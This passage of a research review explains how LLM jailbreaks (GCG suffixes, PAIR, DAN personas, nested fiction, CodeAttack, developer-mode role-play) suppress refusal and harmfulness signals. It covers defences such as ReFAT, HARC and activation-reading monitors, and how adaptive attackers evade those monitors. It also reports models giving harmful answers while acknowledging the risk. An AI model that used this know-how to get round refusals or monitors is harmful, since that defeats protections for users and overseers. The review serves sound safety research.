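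Probe accuracy on attack methods included in training was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, which the researchers describe as lacking safety fine-tuning. They concluded that different methods exploit distinct features.

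Another possible reason the probes failed is that they relied partly on recognising which method a prompt used. Success rates differed greatly between methods, so this could have improved a probe's score in training. It would not help with an unfamiliar method, even if all the methods worked in the same way inside the model.

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer the models. With a linear probe, they added or subtracted one fixed vector, and with a non-linear probe, they adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's prediction changed. The non-linear probes had larger and more reliable effects, which they take as evidence that jailbreak features are not simply directions. However, the step-by-step method, unlike the linear one, also tailored the change to each prompt, which may account for some of the difference.

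*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models. In each model, it identifies the attention head that contributes most to words of refusal and the one that contributes most to words of agreement. It scales each head's activity so that 1 is the normal level on harmful prompts for the refusal head and on harmless prompts for the agreement head.

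| Prompts given to Llama-2 7B | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests alone | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| GCG suffixes | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPTFuzz (automatically varied templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 0.10 | 1.00 |

GCG left the refusal head fully active and increased the agreement head's activity, GPTFuzz mainly reduced the refusal head's activity, and DeepInception reduced the first and increased the second. He and colleagues nonetheless describe a general pattern in which jailbreaks suppress refusal and strengthen agreement. The GCG result also differs from Arditi and colleagues' finding in Qwen 1.8B, where a suffix reduced the output of the heads that write to the refusal direction. However, the two studies used different models and measures, and one head can't represent a process that is spread over many components.

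### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

The studies above average over many prompts, which could hide differences between individual jailbreaks. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) introduces LOCA, a method that explains a single successful jailbreak by searching for the smallest set of changes to the model's activations that makes the model refuse again.

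LOCA starts with a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that the model answers. The two prompts usually differ in length, so LOCA repeats or skips tokens of the original request until each token of the jailbreak prompt has a counterpart. The post-instruction tokens are the same in both prompts, so they match one to one.

LOCA then considers changing one feature at one token. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many directions, most of which people can interpret by looking at the text that activates them. For each token and feature, LOCA estimates how much the change would narrow the gap between the model's first-word predictions for the two prompts:

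predicted change in gap = (g · v) × ((h₀ − h) · v)

Here v is the feature's direction, h is the token's activation in the jailbreak prompt, h₀ is the matching token's activation in the original prompt, and g is the gradient of the gap with respect to h. LOCA picks the change predicted to reduce the gap most and patches the activation only along v. It then recalculates all the estimates and repeats.

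On Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored refusal after an average of 6 to 8 patches in early layers. The other three models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, needed about 9 to 12. Two earlier methods, including Yeo and colleagues', usually failed to restore refusal even after 20 patches. Both methods average their estimates over all tokens and choose every patch at once, so they don't account for differences between tokens or for how one patch changes the effect of the next. But Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt both methods, since neither was designed to explain individual jailbreaks.

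In Llama's early layers, most patches were on tokens of the user's prompt. By the middle layers, they had shifted towards the post-instruction tokens, and those still in the prompt were mostly on punctuation. This fits the earlier evidence that information relevant to refusal moves from the prompt into the post-instruction tokens.

In a case study, Kumar and Ahuja examined a jailbreak that told Llama to act in a special developer mode. Two patches in a middle layer were enough to restore refusal. One strengthened a feature normally active on harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature active on requests for computer code. They infer that the jailbreak both suppressed the signal of harm and made the request resemble a harmless programming task. A single harmfulness direction would capture only the first effect.

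The same jailbreak was harder to interpret in an early layer, where producing a refusal took five patches. The last patch strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, and Kumar and Ahuja could not explain why this led to a refusal. The case study shows that one jailbreak can work in two ways at once, but it does not show that different types of jailbreak work differently, because they did not compare LOCA's explanations across types.

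In a control experiment, LOCA worked equally well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the prompt tokens at random. They suggest that most tokens in the original request carry a similar safety signal, so almost any of them can serve as the source of a patch. If so, some patches may add a general push towards refusal instead of reversing a specific change that the jailbreak made. The jailbreak vectors have the same problem.

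LOCA also measures refusal by the first token of the reply. This fails when the refusal and the jailbroken answer begin with the same word, as happened in 10% of the eligible pairs for Llama and 5.5% for Gemma 2. It can happen when a jailbreak makes the model refuse briefly before answering. LOCA then finds almost no gap to close and can count the model as refusing even when it goes on to give the harmful answer. When Kumar and Ahuja had an automated judge assess full replies to 50 Llama prompts after 20 patches, LOCA still prevented more jailbreaks than the earlier methods.

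## Recognising harm without refusing, and the limits of training on prompts

A jailbreak could stop a model from representing a request as harmful, or it could stop the model from refusing a request that it still represents as harmful. In the first case, safety training should cover more kinds of harmful request. In the second, the problem is the link between recognising harm and refusing.

Early evidence conflicted. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) derived harmfulness vectors from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. The vectors correctly classified over 90% of new instructions. The team then tried two jailbreaks on Vicuna, a hand-written one that worked about half the time and an adversarial suffix that nearly always worked. The model's internal measure of harmfulness stayed largely the same, so they concluded that something else must explain why it complied.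 However, Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix suppressed the refusal direction, and Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found a weaker harmfulness signal in successful jailbreaks, including on Vicuna.

### Two signals at two positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) offered a way to reconcile these results in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last post-instruction token, where the model begins its reply. They chose these positions because deleting the post-instruction tokens, without changing the request, made models refuse far fewer harmful requests.

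At each token position, one cluster came from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. The model's mistakes, all made without a jailbreak, were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. At the last token of the request, these mistakes lay closer to the cluster that matched their content. At the last post-instruction token, they lay closer to the cluster that matched the model's behaviour. The end of the request therefore seems to encode whether the request is harmful, and the end of the prompt seems to encode whether the model will refuse it.

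The harmfulness direction is the difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the request. Zhao and colleagues reported that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering can't show that they have different roles.

The researchers used a reply-inversion test to separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, the model normally answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". The harmful case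 is more informative because adding a direction that represented harm should have made "Certainly" more likely.

A reader of Zhao and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction mainly makes the model produce words of refusal, which vary with context. The test therefore supports a separate harmfulness direction, but doesn't show whether the refusal direction represents a decision to decline or only the words that usually express one.

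On jailbreak prompts, the activations at the end of the prompt generally moved towards the accepted cluster. But for some types of jailbreak, the activations at the end of the request stayed close to the harmful cluster. Zhao and colleagues concluded that some jailbreaks suppress refusal directly while the model still represents the request as harmful.

Token position may also explain part of Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's result. They took their main harmfulness vector at the tag that ends the user's instruction, so it may partly measure refusal. That would fit the smaller drops they usually saw when they averaged the vector over the whole instruction.

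Yeo and colleagues found a similar pattern, but its strength depended on the model. They compared reworded requests that had jailbroken a model with explicit versions that it refused. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal features were 40% less active on the jailbreaks, and harm features only 10% less. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 73% and 49%, and much of the drop in harm features came from the final chat-template tokens.

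Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that successful jailbreaks suppressed about 20 attention heads, mostly in early layers, in each of two Llama models. A similar number, mostly in middle layers, became more active and helped sustain part of the signal along the refusal direction.

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. Under role-play, activations at the request tokens still differed between the two, but the difference weakened at the tokens that introduce the reply. Reversing selected changes at those later tokens restored refusals.

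### Jailbreaks that hide the harm

Some jailbreaks do weaken the harmfulness signal. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both directions before the reply, using successful prompts from three kinds of attack. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, and the results for Qwen-2.5-7B were similar.

| Attack | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (a persona without rules) | Active | Suppressed |
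| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack (computer code disguises the request) | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The PAIR result is hard to explain, because the refusal direction was active and the model still answered. It also conflicts with Chua and colleagues' own summary, in which they write that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. This may be because they measured at layer 27 of 32, where the two directions are most distinct. Researchers usually take the refusal direction from earlier layers, such as layer 12 in Yin and colleagues' work on Llama-3-8B.

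Chua and colleagues also averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply. The harmfulness signal returned strongly for DAN and PAIR and more weakly for CodeAttack. They infer that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it, but too late to change its response. However, they defined this second harmfulness direction by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so harmful text should score highly on it almost by construction. The result shows that information about harm is present during the reply, but not that the model could use it to refuse.

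### The argument about training on prompts

Prompt-level safety training uses only example prompts and desired replies. The research on refusal suggests an argument that it has a built-in weakness:

1. Refusal depends on a signal that the model computes at a few token positions.
2. The text of a prompt can change what those positions read.
3. More example prompts can teach a model to refuse more requests without removing this dependence.

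Good evidence indicates that the positions around the start of the reply matter. Deleting the post-instruction tokens weakens refusal, and Ben-Tov and colleagues stopped most suffix jailbreaks by blocking the path from the suffix to those tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that re-inserting the reply's introductory tokens partway through a harmful reply reveals a much clearer signal of harm than the generated text does, and that this signal becomes clearer further into the reply.

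Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a similar concentration within the reply itself, where safety training often mainly affects the first few tokens. If an attack prevents a refusal at the start, the training does little to stop the rest of the reply. They studied Gemma and Llama-2, which they considered the open models closest to the proprietary systems of the time.

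A few positions can still involve many components, since Siu and colleagues traced the refusal direction to a large share of the network. However, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that jailbreaks on Llama-2 lowered the combined influence of the eight attention heads most important to safety, and that different attacks weakened different heads.

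The broadest evidence that text can change the signal comes from Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They applied four kinds of attack to 400 harmful requests: GCG, PAIR, an automated search for readable prompts, and a set of hand-written templates. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, successful attacks of all four kinds shifted activations away from the refusal direction.

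Yu and colleagues then reset the projection onto this direction to its average value for the original requests, and attack success fell sharply for all four methods. This is more careful than subtracting a jailbreak vector, since it is meant only to restore the normal signal, but it too could override an attack that works mainly through another mechanism. They also measured the direction at the last token of the user's turn, so it may mix harmfulness with refusal. That could explain why PAIR suppressed their refusal direction but not the one that Chua and colleagues used.

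### Training without the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues also tested whether more examples remove the dependence. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests with helpful answers, plus 150 harmless requests that sound risky. One version used these examples in the ordinary way. The other used refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which removes the refusal direction from the activations on some harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway:

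loss = −p · log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − (1 − p) · log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

Here p is the probability of removing the direction. The researchers recalculate the direction every four training steps because training changes the activations. They don't remove it when the finished model runs, except in one test that the table also includes.

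| Attack success rate (%) | GCG | PAIR | Hand-written | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.1 | 29.9 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
| With ordinary refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
| With ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.5 | 69.7 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| With ordinary refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| With ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 61.4 | 38.4 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
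| With ordinary refusal training | 54.7 | 29.5 | 9.9 | 44.2 |
| With ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 18.8 |

Ordinary refusal training did little to protect against GCG. It worked much better against hand-written jailbreaks on Mistral and Gemma, but the last column shows that all three models still depended heavily on the refusal direction. ReFAT's low figures in that column are unsurprising because it trains on almost the same intervention. Its results against GCG and PAIR are more informative because its training data included neither attack. MMLU scores fell by less than one point or rose slightly.

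Training on examples chosen to match an attack helped more. Yu and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly runs GCG during training and adds the resulting prompts to the training data. The method reduced GCG's success rate from 63.5% to 22.7% on Mistral, but only from 27.1% to 22.5% on Llama. With the refusal direction removed, both models still gave harmful answers about 44% of the time. This supports the claim that a model can learn to resist more prompts while still depending on the refusal direction.

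Training can usefully target more than the refusal direction. On Llama, two methods that train against other internal disturbances did slightly better than ReFAT against GCG, holding the attack's success rate to 9.1% and 11.8%, but they required about ten times as much computation. ReFAT failed on some GCG prompts that led Llama to answer in another language or in very informal English. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the refusal direction from more varied text.

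### Strengthening both signals

Chua and colleagues took a nearly opposite approach. ReFAT teaches a model to refuse without the refusal direction, whereas Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling (HARC) trains harmful requests to activate both directions. For each harmful request, it adds this term to the training loss:

max(0, m − cos(h₁, v_harm)) + max(0, m − cos(h₂, v_refusal))

h₁ is the activation at the last token of the request, h₂ is the activation at a post-instruction token, and m is a minimum target. If m is 0.5 and a persona jailbreak gives similarities of 0.6 and 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal. A matching term discourages both signals on harmless requests, and similar terms apply during the reply. Training raises each signal separately, so it doesn't directly make one cause the other.

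Chua and colleagues compared HARC with supervised fine-tuning on the same examples and with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on a different dataset. They averaged attack success over PAIR, CodeAttack, persuasion and nested fictional scenes. They also measured how often the models refused harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Rate (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless refused | Qwen-2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen-2.5-7B: harmless refused |
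|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0 | 10.9 | 63.2 | 9.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.7 | 23.9 | 25.7 | 33.9 |
| DPO | 6.7 | 48.8 | 32.4 | 16.5 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 2.6 |

These results count against a strong version of the argument about prompt-level training. Both methods that used only examples made the attacks much less successful, and DPO did better than HARC on Llama. Their main drawback was that the models refused more harmless prompts. HARC avoided this, but it also includes a term that keeps the model's replies to harmless requests close to the original model's. Supervised fine-tuning had no such term, so some of HARC's advantage may come from that term rather than from the two directions.

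HARC reduced CodeAttack's success rate only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. CodeAttack prompts barely activate either direction, so HARC has little signal to strengthen. Chua and colleagues did not test HARC on GCG suffixes or against attackers who know the defence. They also found that someone with access to the model's weights could undo the defence with a little fine-tuning.

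Safety training that uses only prompts and replies need not be shallow, because better use of examples can also extend its effect further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. The staged version raised a measure of how strongly the models suppress unsafe text from 3.3 to 9.0 between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply.

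Safety training examples may still leave different weaknesses in different models. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data in supervised fine-tuning with examples from other public datasets. Models from the same pretraining run still had far more similar weaknesses than models from different runs, by almost the same margin as before. The most successful of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the pretraining data. Adding examples to fix one model's weaknesses may therefore miss another model's weaknesses.

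### Newer and larger models

Most of these experiments used open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Ordinary training may already have made some models harder to jailbreak. Yeo and colleagues found GCG ineffective on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Yin and colleagues needed pairs in which the model refused the original request but answered the jailbreak. From about 10,000 attack samples, they found only 378 such pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

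A model that resists one attack may still have the underlying weakness. Reworded harmful requests succeeded 70% of the time on both models that Yeo and colleagues studied, but Ben-Tov and colleagues' GCG suffixes worked on one of them.

Some evidence comes from newer and larger models. In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found that one of the three largest shifts with suffixes was towards a feature for fulfilling requests written in cipher. Chua and colleagues extended their analysis to Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, where the layers that best separated the two directions lay at similar relative depths. The original versions of these larger models were more vulnerable to the attacks. On the 70B model, HARC reduced CodeAttack's success from 68.8% to 24.2% and that of the other three attacks to below 1%.

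Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Qin and colleagues observed harmful answers under role-play from models that write out their reasoning, even when that reasoning acknowledged the risk. This resembles recognising harm without refusing, but written reasoning does not directly measure a model's internal signals.

### Monitors that read activations

If a harmfulness signal survives a jailbreak, a separate monitor can detect it and block the reply. Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activations lie closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to detect unsafe content. The signal also changed little when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. However, harmfulness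 directions differed between categories of risk, so a monitor may need examples from many categories.

Yin and colleagues built a detector that combines signals from many components and needs no training. On Llama-3-8B, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed harm and false alarms, averaged 0.888 across ten benchmarks. WildGuard, a dedicated safety classifier, scored 0.880. The detector was less reliable on Llama-2-7B, where it scored 0.752.

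In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a linear probe on activations from all its layers and evaluated it on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They compared the probe with separate classifiers, setting each to refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. The probe was nearly as robust as the separate classifiers, and combining the two worked better because they tended to make different mistakes.

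Attackers can also adapt to a monitor. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found that one activation-based monitor was less robust than reported against an attacker who knew how it worked, although a monitor that compared several layers resisted such attacks better.
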